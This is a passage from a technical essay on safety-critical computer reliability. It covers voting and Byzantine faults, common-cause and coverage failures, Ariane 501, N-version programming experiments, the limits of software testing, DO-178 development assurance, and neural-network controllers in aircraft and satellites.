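Voting works if the healthy computers all receive the same data. The SIFT designers found that a faulty unit can prevent this. SIFT's processors had to keep their clocks within about 50 microseconds of each other. Traditionally, each of three clocks set itself to the middle of the three times it read.

Wensley and colleagues report a proof that no method of synchronizing three clocks can guarantee that the two good ones stay together when the third is faulty. If clock A is slightly earlier than clock B, a faulty clock C can send A a time earlier than A's own and send B a time later than B's own. Each good clock's time is then the middle of the three it compares, so neither makes a correction, and A and B drift apart until the system fails. The method Wensley and colleagues use needs at least four clocks to tolerate one such fault, and in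 general more than 3M to tolerate M.

Wensley and colleagues' project became best known for the general form of this puzzle, the Byzantine generals problem. It means that a single failure can be harmful, contrary to the three-state chain above. For cases without good data, NASA's guidance on spacecraft avionics suggests assuming that perhaps 10% of failures are severe ones such as this. If any one such failure can defeat a three-computer system, the probability of system failure from this cause is 3λ × 0.1 × 10 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ per ten-hour flight, a hundred times the simple chain's figure.

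### One cause, several failures

The formula 3(λt)² also depends on the computers failing independently. A *common-cause failure* disables several at once. Engineers often represent such failures by a *beta factor*, β, the share of a computer's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. With β = 1%, the three voting computers have a common-cause failure rate of

βλ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

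Over ten hours this gives a common-cause failure probability of 10⁻⁵, more than three times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ from independent failures. Adding computers would hardly help, because with five computers, of which any three form a majority, the probability from independent failures falls to about 10⁻⁸ but the common-cause probability stays at 10⁻⁵.

A common-cause rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a β of 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000. Counting failures in service can confirm a share that small only after computers of that type have failed hundreds of thousands of times. Designers therefore look for shared causes one by one. NASA describes three searches. One covers the places where redundant parts sit close together, another covers threats such as fire, leaking fluid or strong radio emissions, and the third covers causes that copies have in common, such as a design defect.

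Using different kinds of equipment, known as *dissimilar redundancy*, removes some of these causes. The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and re-entry, four ran the same primary software and checked each other, while the fifth ran backup software written by a different company in case a mistake in the primary software disabled all four. NASA's *HR-31*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, gives the Russian Soyuz capsule as a non-computer example. The capsule normally steers itself during re-entry, but it can come down on a ballistic path if it loses its main attitude control.

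The handbook notes that dissimilar equipment can still share a weakness, such as power cables that all run through one conduit. No established number exists for how much a dissimilar backup reduces β, so an analyst who gives it credit in the calculation relies mostly on judgement.

### Faults that go undetected

With only two computers, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. Each must therefore detect its own faults and switch itself off, which it does with a probability equal to the coverage C. If an undetected fault in either computer is enough to bring down the system, uncovered failures occur at the rate

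2λ(1 − C) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

for a coverage of 99.9%. To reduce this to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the computers would have to catch all but five faults in a million.

Adding computers makes the problem worse because each one adds its own undetected faults. The next table uses the same assumptions for systems that need only one working computer, on a ten-hour flight with λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

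| Self-checking computers | Failure probability, perfect coverage | Failure probability, 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

With perfect coverage, each extra computer cuts the failure probability by a factor of a thousand. With 99.9% coverage, adding a third computer doesn't reduce the failure probability, and adding a fourth increases it. *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems* likewise attributes most failures in systems with ample spares to errors in detecting, isolating or replacing a faulty part, and few to running out of working parts.

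Coverage of 99.9% is also hard to reach. According to NASA, engineers typically assume less than 50% for built-in self-tests and for watchdog timers, which restart a computer that stops responding. At 50% coverage, the two-computer system has 10⁻⁴ uncovered failures per hour, which equals the total failure rate of a single computer. This makes voting attractive, because it exposes a wrong result even if nobody anticipated the fault that caused it.

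NASA compared two models of a primary computer with one backup. In the first, the backup always took over when the primary failed, and in the second it missed some failures. Reliability over one year was 62% higher in the first model. False alarms also matter, because switching off healthy computers uses up the system's redundancy.

### Putting the aircraft into the calculation

All of these models count working computers but leave out the vehicle. González and colleagues instead test whether the control loop stays stable while computers fail and recover, and they treat an unstable loop as already failed.

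As a one-variable example, let x be the aircraft's deviation from its intended pitch. In each cycle, x shrinks to 0.9 times its previous value if the computer is working and grows to 1.1 times that value if no command arrives. Two computers are each out of action 10% of the time, but outages average 1.1 cycles on one and ten cycles on the other.

An availability calculation scores both computers at 90%. González and colleagues apply *mean-square stability*, which requires the average of x² over all possible sequences of outages to settle down instead of growing without limit. During an outage, x² grows by a factor of 1.1² = 1.21 per cycle. For the computer with long outages, an outage continues into the next cycle with probability 0.9. The product, 1.21 × 0.9 = 1.089, is greater than 1, so x² grows faster than long outages become rare, and the average diverges. For the computer with short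 outages, the product is 1.21 × 0.1 = 0.121, and that loop is stable.

For a real aircraft, x is a list of quantities, and the factors 0.9 and 1.1 become matrices:

x(k+1) = A_ρ(k) x(k)

Here k numbers the cycles, and ρ(k) is the state of a Markov chain that records which computers are working in cycle k. The matrix A changes whenever the chain changes state. Engineers call this a *Markov jump linear system*. To test its stability, they combine the matrices with the chain's transition probabilities Π into one large matrix:

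𝒜 = (Πᵀ ⊗ I) diag(A₀ ⊗ A₀, A₁ ⊗ A₁, …)

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of another and serves here as the matrix counterpart of squaring. I is the identity matrix. The system is mean-square stable exactly when every eigenvalue of 𝒜 has magnitude below 1. In the one-variable example, the largest eigenvalue is 0.85 for the short outages and 1.09 for the long ones.

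González and colleagues ran this test on their F-16 model with one, two and three computers, each with both types of actuator. They varied the probability that a working computer still works in the next cycle and the probability that a failed one stays failed, each between 0 and 1. The model was stable over the widest range of values with three computers and an actuator that repeats the last command, and over the narrowest range with one computer and an actuator that goes to zero.

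The method is better at ranking designs than at predicting catastrophes, because mean-square stability describes long-run behaviour and an aircraft in a stable loop can still leave its safe range during one bad outage. The paper's plots of reliability against time assume, rather than calculate for the F-16, that the aircraft becomes impossible to stabilise at λt = π, which is about 31,400 hours when λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour. The calculation also grows quickly. With four aircraft quantities, four controller quantities and three computers, 𝒜 already has 512 rows.

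### Tolerating a few bad commands

Most control loops tolerate an occasional missing or corrupted command, because the next one arrives a few milliseconds later. *Lower-Bounding the MTTF for systems with (m,k) constraints*, by Gujarati, Nasri and Brandenburg, uses this tolerance to derive a lower bound on a loop's mean time to failure (MTTF). The loop's computers and network are exposed to electromagnetic interference, which can flip bits in memory, corrupt messages or crash a computer. The loop keeps working as long as at least m of any k consecutive cycles are correct.

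Their calculation starts from F, an upper bound on the probability that any one cycle goes wrong. The loop fails in cycle n if that cycle is wrong and completes a set of k − m + 1 wrong cycles among the last k, provided that no such set has occurred before. The first part has the probability

C(k−1, k−m) × F^(k−m+1) × (1 − F)^(m−1)

where C(k−1, k−m) is the number of ways to place the earlier wrong cycles. The exact probability that no failure has occurred before takes too long to compute, since it involves every possible pattern of right and wrong cycles, so they use a known lower bound instead. Adding up the results over many values of n gives a mean time that the loop should at least reach.

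For a loop running at 100 cycles a second with F = 10⁻⁴, the first wrong cycle comes after 100 seconds on average. If the loop can tolerate two wrong cycles in any five, the formula gives a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹² per cycle and a mean time to failure of roughly 460,000 hours. If it can tolerate only two in any hundred, the mean falls to about 580 hours. The mean time to failure therefore depends as much on how long the vehicle takes to recover from a bad command as on how often bad commands occur.

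Gujarati and colleagues compared their bound with simulations for three values of F and three pairs of m and k. The bound was always below the simulated mean but roughly the same order of magnitude, and for small F it took far less time to compute than the simulations. A lower bound is safe here because it can only understate how long the loop will last.

The result depends heavily on wrong cycles being independent. Gujarati and colleagues support this assumption by basing F on the highest measured interference rates, so that the bound applies to each cycle regardless of the previous one. The assumption doesn't fit faults that persist. If one cycle in 10,000 is still wrong on average, but each wrong cycle has an even chance of being followed by another, three wrong cycles in a row occur about every 13 minutes. The loop that tolerates two wrong cycles in five would then last minutes instead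 of half a century.

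## Software and the limits of testing, 1985 to 1995

The reliability calculation for redundant computers assumes that failures are random and independent, and software breaks both assumptions. Because a program doesn't wear out, any fault in it has been there since someone wrote or last changed it. If three computers run the same program on the same inputs, a fault produces the same wrong output on all three in the same cycle, and the voter passes it on as a unanimous result.

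### Ariane 501

The first flight of the European Ariane 5 launcher, on 4 June 1996, ended in failure. The launcher had two inertial reference units, one active and one a backup, which measured its attitude and motion using identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units stopped almost simultaneously about 37 seconds into the flight.

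Each unit had failed to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer because the number was too large. Carrone (2016) explains in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* that the main computer couldn't switch to the backup because the backup had stopped one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the launcher broke up.

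Losing both units was practically certain on this trajectory, although the probability of losing both in the first 40 seconds would have been about 10⁻¹² if each had failed at random at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. This was wrong for one of them on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

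The specification also required a unit to shut down after any such error. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably healthy. In this case, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

### Whether a program has a failure probability

Engineers disagree about whether a failure probability means anything for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Some reject the idea and treat such a program as simply right or wrong. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that probabilities require random failure events, which software doesn't produce. Carrone likewise considers probabilistic methods invalid for faults that people introduce in specification and design.

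Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so adding up the failure rates of the parts would have missed this accident.

Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But they point out that it runs in an environment that supplies its inputs at random, so its errors also occur at random. The *operational distribution* describes how often each situation occurs in real use. If Q(x) is the probability of input x under that distribution, and F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, its failure probability per input is

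p = sum of Q(x) over all x in F

Suppose an automatic landing program gives a wrong command only when a strong gust coincides with a brief loss of the altimeter signal. If the two coincide on one landing in ten million, the program's failure probability is 10⁻⁷ per landing. At a windier airport, where they coincide on one landing in 100,000, the same program's failure probability is 10⁻⁵. The Ariane software likewise had a low failure probability on Ariane 4's trajectories and a very high one on Ariane 5's.

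A program that handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p has a failure rate of about λ = Kp per hour. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours requires p to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. This calculation assumes that successive inputs are independent, but in a control loop each input closely resembles the one before, so failures tend to come in bursts. It can therefore make more sense to count how often the vehicle enters a situation in which the program fails.

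The second view can also account for the Mars Polar Lander if "failure" means a bad outcome for the whole control loop. By that definition, the lander had a high failure probability, because unfolding the legs normally produced the spurious signals. Leveson's objection still matters in practice, since an analyst who overlooks a situation can't give it the right weight in the operational distribution.

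### Programs written independently

*N-version programming* applies dissimilar redundancy to software. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares their outputs. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely with backup procedures.

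The potential gain is large if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one execution in a million and run once a second. With independent failures, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution at some point in an hour is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

Without independence, they put it anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

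In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They estimated that this represented about 20 years of operation, because each input stood for an unusual event that a real system might see every ten minutes.

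The versions were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To see how often two or more should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson used the measured failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)
P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]
P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

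Some of the shared faults came from mathematical misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one overlooked the case where three points lie on a straight line and form a 180-degree angle at the middle point. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in a second, and the first version failed every time the second did. The students found the same parts of the problem difficult, though they hadn't copied from one another.

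Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on classroom programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. In their own experiment with six versions, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this experiment hadn't tested independence, because different faults can also make versions fail on the same input. Later testing uncovered five more faults in the six versions, including another identical pair, so identical faults made up a much larger share of those that had survived the earlier testing. A NASA-led study of 20 versions from four universities, using methods close to those of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

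In Knight and Leveson's experiment on N-version programming, three versions combined by a vote failed on average on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for a single version. They didn't conclude that the technique was useless, but the average for three versions would have been about one per million if the failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each to write three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

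| | Knight and Leveson, students | Ron and colleagues, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Coincident failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three with a vote | About 40 | 131 |

Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing the two experiments, counts between 424 and 426 coincident failures within each language. Since there were only 429 in all, at least 416 inputs must have made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity behind theirs. Still, 68% of the possible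 groups of three programs had no failures when they voted. Voting does improve reliability, but the improvement has to be measured, because multiplying the individual failure probabilities gives the wrong answer.

### What a failure-free test can prove

Suppose a program runs for n hours on inputs from its operational distribution without a single failure. If its failure rate is λ, the probability of such a clean test is exp(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

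exp(−λn) = 0.05
λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, the chance of completing n hours of testing without a failure would be less than 5%. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers therefore need about three billion hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to support (per hour) | Failure-free hours | Duration on one test rig | Duration on 1,000 rigs |
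|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If programmers correct the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, the count of tests starts again. The bound also assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that real use resembles the test, which was not true of Ariane 5.

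### Why other kinds of testing don't help enough

Butler and Finelli looked at ways around this limit and concluded that none would make it practical to measure failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. One was the *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. If the trend continued, a program handling ten inputs a second would need 23 bugs removed to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

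Faster testing helps only if the real system receives inputs rarely. If a test takes 0.1 seconds and the system gets one input a day, engineers could expect to need about 16 months to test for a ten-hour failure probability of 10⁻⁹. With one input a month, they would need 16 days. A flight controller gets at least ten inputs a second, so they would need more than a million years. Someone also has to determine whether each output is correct, which can take longer than running the program.

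N-version programming doesn't avoid the problem either. For any two versions A and B,

Pr(both fail) = Pr(A fails) × Pr(B fails) + correlation term

where the correlation term is whatever must be added to the product to give the true probability. Engineers can estimate the product from tests of each version. But the correlation term enters the system's failure probability directly, so it must be as small as the target, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

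Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger of assuming independence with two program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. Engineers might take this as evidence of independence and underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often, but they can't establish it for programs that almost never fail.

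Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options for regulators, who could either accept higher failure rates or stop expecting experiments to confirm the rates they require.

### Bayesian arguments

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They gave the unknown failure rate a probability distribution and updated it by Bayes' theorem. Someone with no idea of the rate might begin with a uniform prior, which gives all possible rates equal weight. After n hours without a failure, the distribution of λ has density n exp(−nλ). The probability of surviving another t hours is then

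∫₀^∞ n exp(−nλ) × exp(−tλ) dλ = n/(n + t)

When t = n, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for the next ten hours without failing is 99%, which is good for an office computer but far too low for an airliner.

A more optimistic prior leads to a better prediction, but the prediction then depends mostly on the prior rather than the test. Suppose an engineer wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours and can test for 10,000. With a prior of the same exponential form, the engineer must start with as much confidence as 999,990,000 failure-free hours would have provided, so the test supplies only one part in 100,000 of the total.

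Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good development methods, earlier products and redundant designs. Such evidence can justify some confidence in a program, but they found no way to combine it that would support a claimed failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Development assurance

Aviation regulators therefore rely on *development assurance*, which is confidence based on the rigour of the development process, rather than asking for a software failure rate. The main standard is DO-178, first published in 1982 by RTCA, a US aviation standards body.

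Under DO-178, the more severe the possible consequences of a software failure, the more strictly developers must work. The levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. DO-178C, the 2011 revision, has 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and for many Level A objectives someone other than the author must verify the work.

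Level A also requires developers to show through testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys a spoiler only when the wheels are on the ground and the thrust lever is at idle, developers must test the case where both conditions are true and each case where only one is. A decision with ten such conditions has 1,024 possible combinations but often needs only 11 tests.

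Passing Level A doesn't justify assigning the software a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The safety assessment combines hardware failure rates with software development assurance, but it doesn't multiply the two. Similarly, the Ariane inquiry board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

Critics object that nobody knows how much this process improves safety. Level A demands more work than Level C, but Butler and Finelli's reasoning implies that no experiment of practical length could show which methods produce fewer failures at such low rates. IEC 61508 goes further and assigns numerical failure rates to its levels. Carrone warns that developers may be unable to prove that software meets these rates. Ladkin (2005) advises against claiming ultra-low dangerous failure rates that cannot be demonstrated.

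Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify the reliability of some software, though probably not all. Where they can, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

Development assurance is also weak against mistakes in the requirements, because developers can show that a program meets its specification even when the program is dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had let it act on a single sensor.

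Defenders of DO-178 reply that airliners dependent on flight control software have flown for hundreds of millions of hours with no fatal accident known to have been caused by a mistake in coding the requirements. This record is good evidence that the process works, but it can't confirm that the software meets the target. Even 300 million hours without such an accident would support only a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and only if the software had been the same throughout. The hours actually come from different programs, many of which have changed.

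Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby helped develop a probabilistic argument for development assurance. Careful development can give some confidence that a program contains no dangerous faults. In the earlier example of a fleet that flies 90 million hours, a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a 91% chance of no catastrophe. A 91% probability that the program has no dangerous faults gives at least the same chance, and is much easier to support with evidence than a measured rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

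The two claims differ in what happens if the program does contain a dangerous fault. If that fault causes a catastrophe once in a million hours, the expected number of catastrophes is 90 instead of 0.09, unless someone finds the fault or grounds the fleet first.

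## Neural networks as controllers, 1990s onwards

Development assurance relies on people writing down what a program should do and then writing code that does it. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on its *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. A training procedure sets the weights by reducing the network's error on examples or by increasing a numerical reward.

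Control engineers at first wanted neural networks to assist conventional controllers. In *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* (1990), Stengel called artificial intelligence methods adjuncts to conventional design rather than alternatives to it. He wrote about machines that keep working after a part breaks and set aside design mistakes as a separate issue, but these mistakes became the main difficulty with neural networks.

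### An F-15 that learned in flight

NASA flew an assisting neural network in early 2006 on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight computer held the left stabilator at a fixed angle to simulate a failure. The two stabilators, movable surfaces at the tail, provide most of the control in pitch and roll. With one frozen, a pitch command had half its usual effect and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

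Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to a conventional control law. They had 23 weights in total and ran on a single processor with no backup. The redundant flight computers contained limits and safety monitors. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changed each weight W by

ΔW = −G × (U × B + damping) × 0.0125

Here U measures how far the aircraft's response was from the desired one, B is the input that the weight multiplies, and G sets the speed of learning. The networks adapted only to errors above a threshold, called the *dead zone*, so that trivial errors wouldn't keep changing the weights. The designers set this threshold at 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

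Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without the simulated failure, they rated it 2 or 3. With the frozen stabilator and without the neural networks, one pilot gave ratings of 5 and 6 on his first attempt, but later ratings were between 2 and 4. The pilots had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally.

With the networks on, one pilot gave only ratings of 2 and 3. The other gave a 7 for precise control in roll in two of his three tests, because his own corrections kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch correction. A stronger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was rocking, so the roll network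 didn't learn. A smaller dead zone might have made the networks too sensitive.

No part had failed in these tests, and the safety monitors rarely disengaged the system. Bosworth reports that they did so only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

A network that learns in flight has no fixed failure rate. On the F-15, the same simulated failure left the networks with different weights depending on the pilot, and a rate measured with one set of weights may not apply to another. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends mapping how such a system has changed after each round of learning. A simpler solution is to train the network before flight and freeze its weights, so that it always gives the same output for the same input.

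### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in tables. Once a second, it takes the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It then recommends no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics.

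An alternative design uses 45 neural networks that together need about 3 MB. Each network approximates the table for one of five previous recommendations and one of nine ranges of time to loss of vertical separation. The networks also run faster and alert the aircraft earlier.

The networks are smaller than the tables but don't reproduce them exactly, and there is little time to recover from bad advice. In an example from Clavière and colleagues, the aircraft detects an intruder 8,000 feet away, and the two fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. If they fly straight at each other, they come within 500 feet, which counts as a collision, in less than six seconds. The system can give at most about six recommendations in that time. Clavière and colleagues point out that the design came without a proof that it prevents a collision from every starting position. They propose a formal verification method,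 which covers all cases mathematically instead of testing some of them.

### Steering from camera images

ACAS Xu's networks receive a few numbers with clear meanings, whereas in *end-to-end* driving a network receives camera images or other raw sensor data and directly outputs driving actions such as steering. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University steered a van this way in the late 1980s. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) describes the later procedure, in which developers train a much larger network on a large collection of images or other sensor data, evaluate it in a simulator and then let it drive.

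An end-to-end network learns which features of the road matter, so nobody has to define a kerb or a lane marking, but its decisions are very hard to explain. If a car with separate stages for perception and planning fails to brake for a cyclist, engineers can check whether the perception stage detected the cyclist. An end-to-end network may have no intermediate result that shows this.

### A satellite controller trained in simulation

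On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned the German satellite InnoCube to a commanded orientation and held it there. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. However, *AI Pilots*, a newsletter article by Space Ambition, reports that in 2023 a system with neural networks on the European satellite OPS-SAT processed images of the Earth and sent commands to the reaction wheels. *LeLaR* discusses another OPS-SAT project, whose AI controller ran only in simulation and on the ground. It is therefore unsettled which satellite was first.

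InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and turns by changing the speeds of three reaction wheels. Every second, its network takes in 39 numbers that describe the satellite's current and previous state, and outputs a torque for each wheel. The team trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, which tries out a network's actions and adjusts its weights to increase a reward. In simulation, the reward rose when the satellite approached the target orientation and fell when it rotated fast. The team varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and added sensor noise, so that the network wouldn't depend on an exact match between simulator and satellite.

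In the first test, the network brought all three angles to within 1° of the target after 114 seconds and kept them there for the next 276 seconds. The real wheels could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after start-up, and sometimes stopped responding near zero speed. The simulated wheels used in training had neither problem, but the network still reached the target once the real wheels responded. A retrained version made seven turns in a row on 17 December and took 44 to 96 seconds to settle after each.

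These tests show that a controller trained in simulation can work in orbit, but they provide almost no information about rare failures. Safety and power constraints limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes. Even 100 experiments without a failure would total only 25 hours, enough to show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.12 per hour. The satellite tracked its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, so the reported errors don't include any drift in those readings.

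InnoCube was a low-risk choice for a first test because it has a safe state. If it rotates faster than 20° per second, a monitor switches the network off, and the satellite can tumble without running out of power. A lander has no such safe state during its descent. The newsletter Space Ambition reports that India's Chandrayaan-3 used a neural network to find a safe landing spot on the Moon in August 2023, but a newsletter is weak evidence of how a lander was designed. According to the same article, neural controllers for docking and for launch from Mars had been tested only in simulation.

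### Software checks that no longer work

DO-178 requires developers to trace each requirement to code, but no particular weight in a driving network implements "stop for pedestrians". On the F-15, engineers could find the weight that made the aircraft rock, because there were only 23 weights and each multiplied a named quantity. Vision networks have millions or billions of weights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that engineers can't find gaps and errors in such networks by inspecting them.

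Code coverage, the share of a program that tests have run, is easy to achieve for a network but provides little evidence about how it behaves. The program repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test can execute almost every line. In many networks, each *neuron* adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result only if it is positive. A small set of tests may switch every neuron both on and off, which would meet the Level A rule that each condition must be shown to affect the outcome. But 300 such neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations, and the network can apply a different formula in each.

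Testers also need to know what the right output is. Clavière and colleagues describe a typical network's training examples as a specification that covers only isolated points. ACAS Xu is unusual because its tables list the outputs its networks should produce, although training doesn't guarantee that the networks will match them. Perception has no complete specification, because nobody can list every way a pedestrian may look, such as when carrying a ladder, wearing a costume or standing half hidden behind a van.

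A network can behave unexpectedly between the tested points. InnoCube's conventional controller computes its torque from a short formula, so an engineer who has tested it at 10° and 20° from the target can predict its behaviour at 15°. Such predictions can fail badly for networks that process images. The National Academies show a picture of a school bus that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classified correctly. After a change too small for people to see, the network classified the picture as an ostrich.

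Butler and Finelli's definition of a program's failure probability still applies, but engineers can't easily find the inputs on which a network fails. For a network whose input is a temperature, Valiaveedu suggests dividing the temperatures into ranges and using test results to estimate a failure probability for each range. This works for one or two inputs, but ten ranges for each of InnoCube's 39 inputs would give 10³⁹ combinations to test, and a camera image has far more inputs.

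The National Academies also compare the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards can require for critical subsystems. They consider this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. However, the two figures measure different things, because some errors on photographs would be harmless on the road and a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames.

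Successive frames are nearly identical, so a pedestrian whose clothing confuses the network in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. If errors were independent, a network that missed a pedestrian in 5% of frames would miss the same one ten times in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. The true probability is much higher and has to be measured.

### A correct network on faulty hardware

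A hardware fault can also corrupt a network and make it give a wrong output. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in a chip, and the effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Engineers can measure how often this happens by putting the processor in a neutron beam. They divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons received per square centimetre, then multiply by the natural flux:

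λ = (errors / neutrons per cm² in the test) × natural neutrons per cm² per hour

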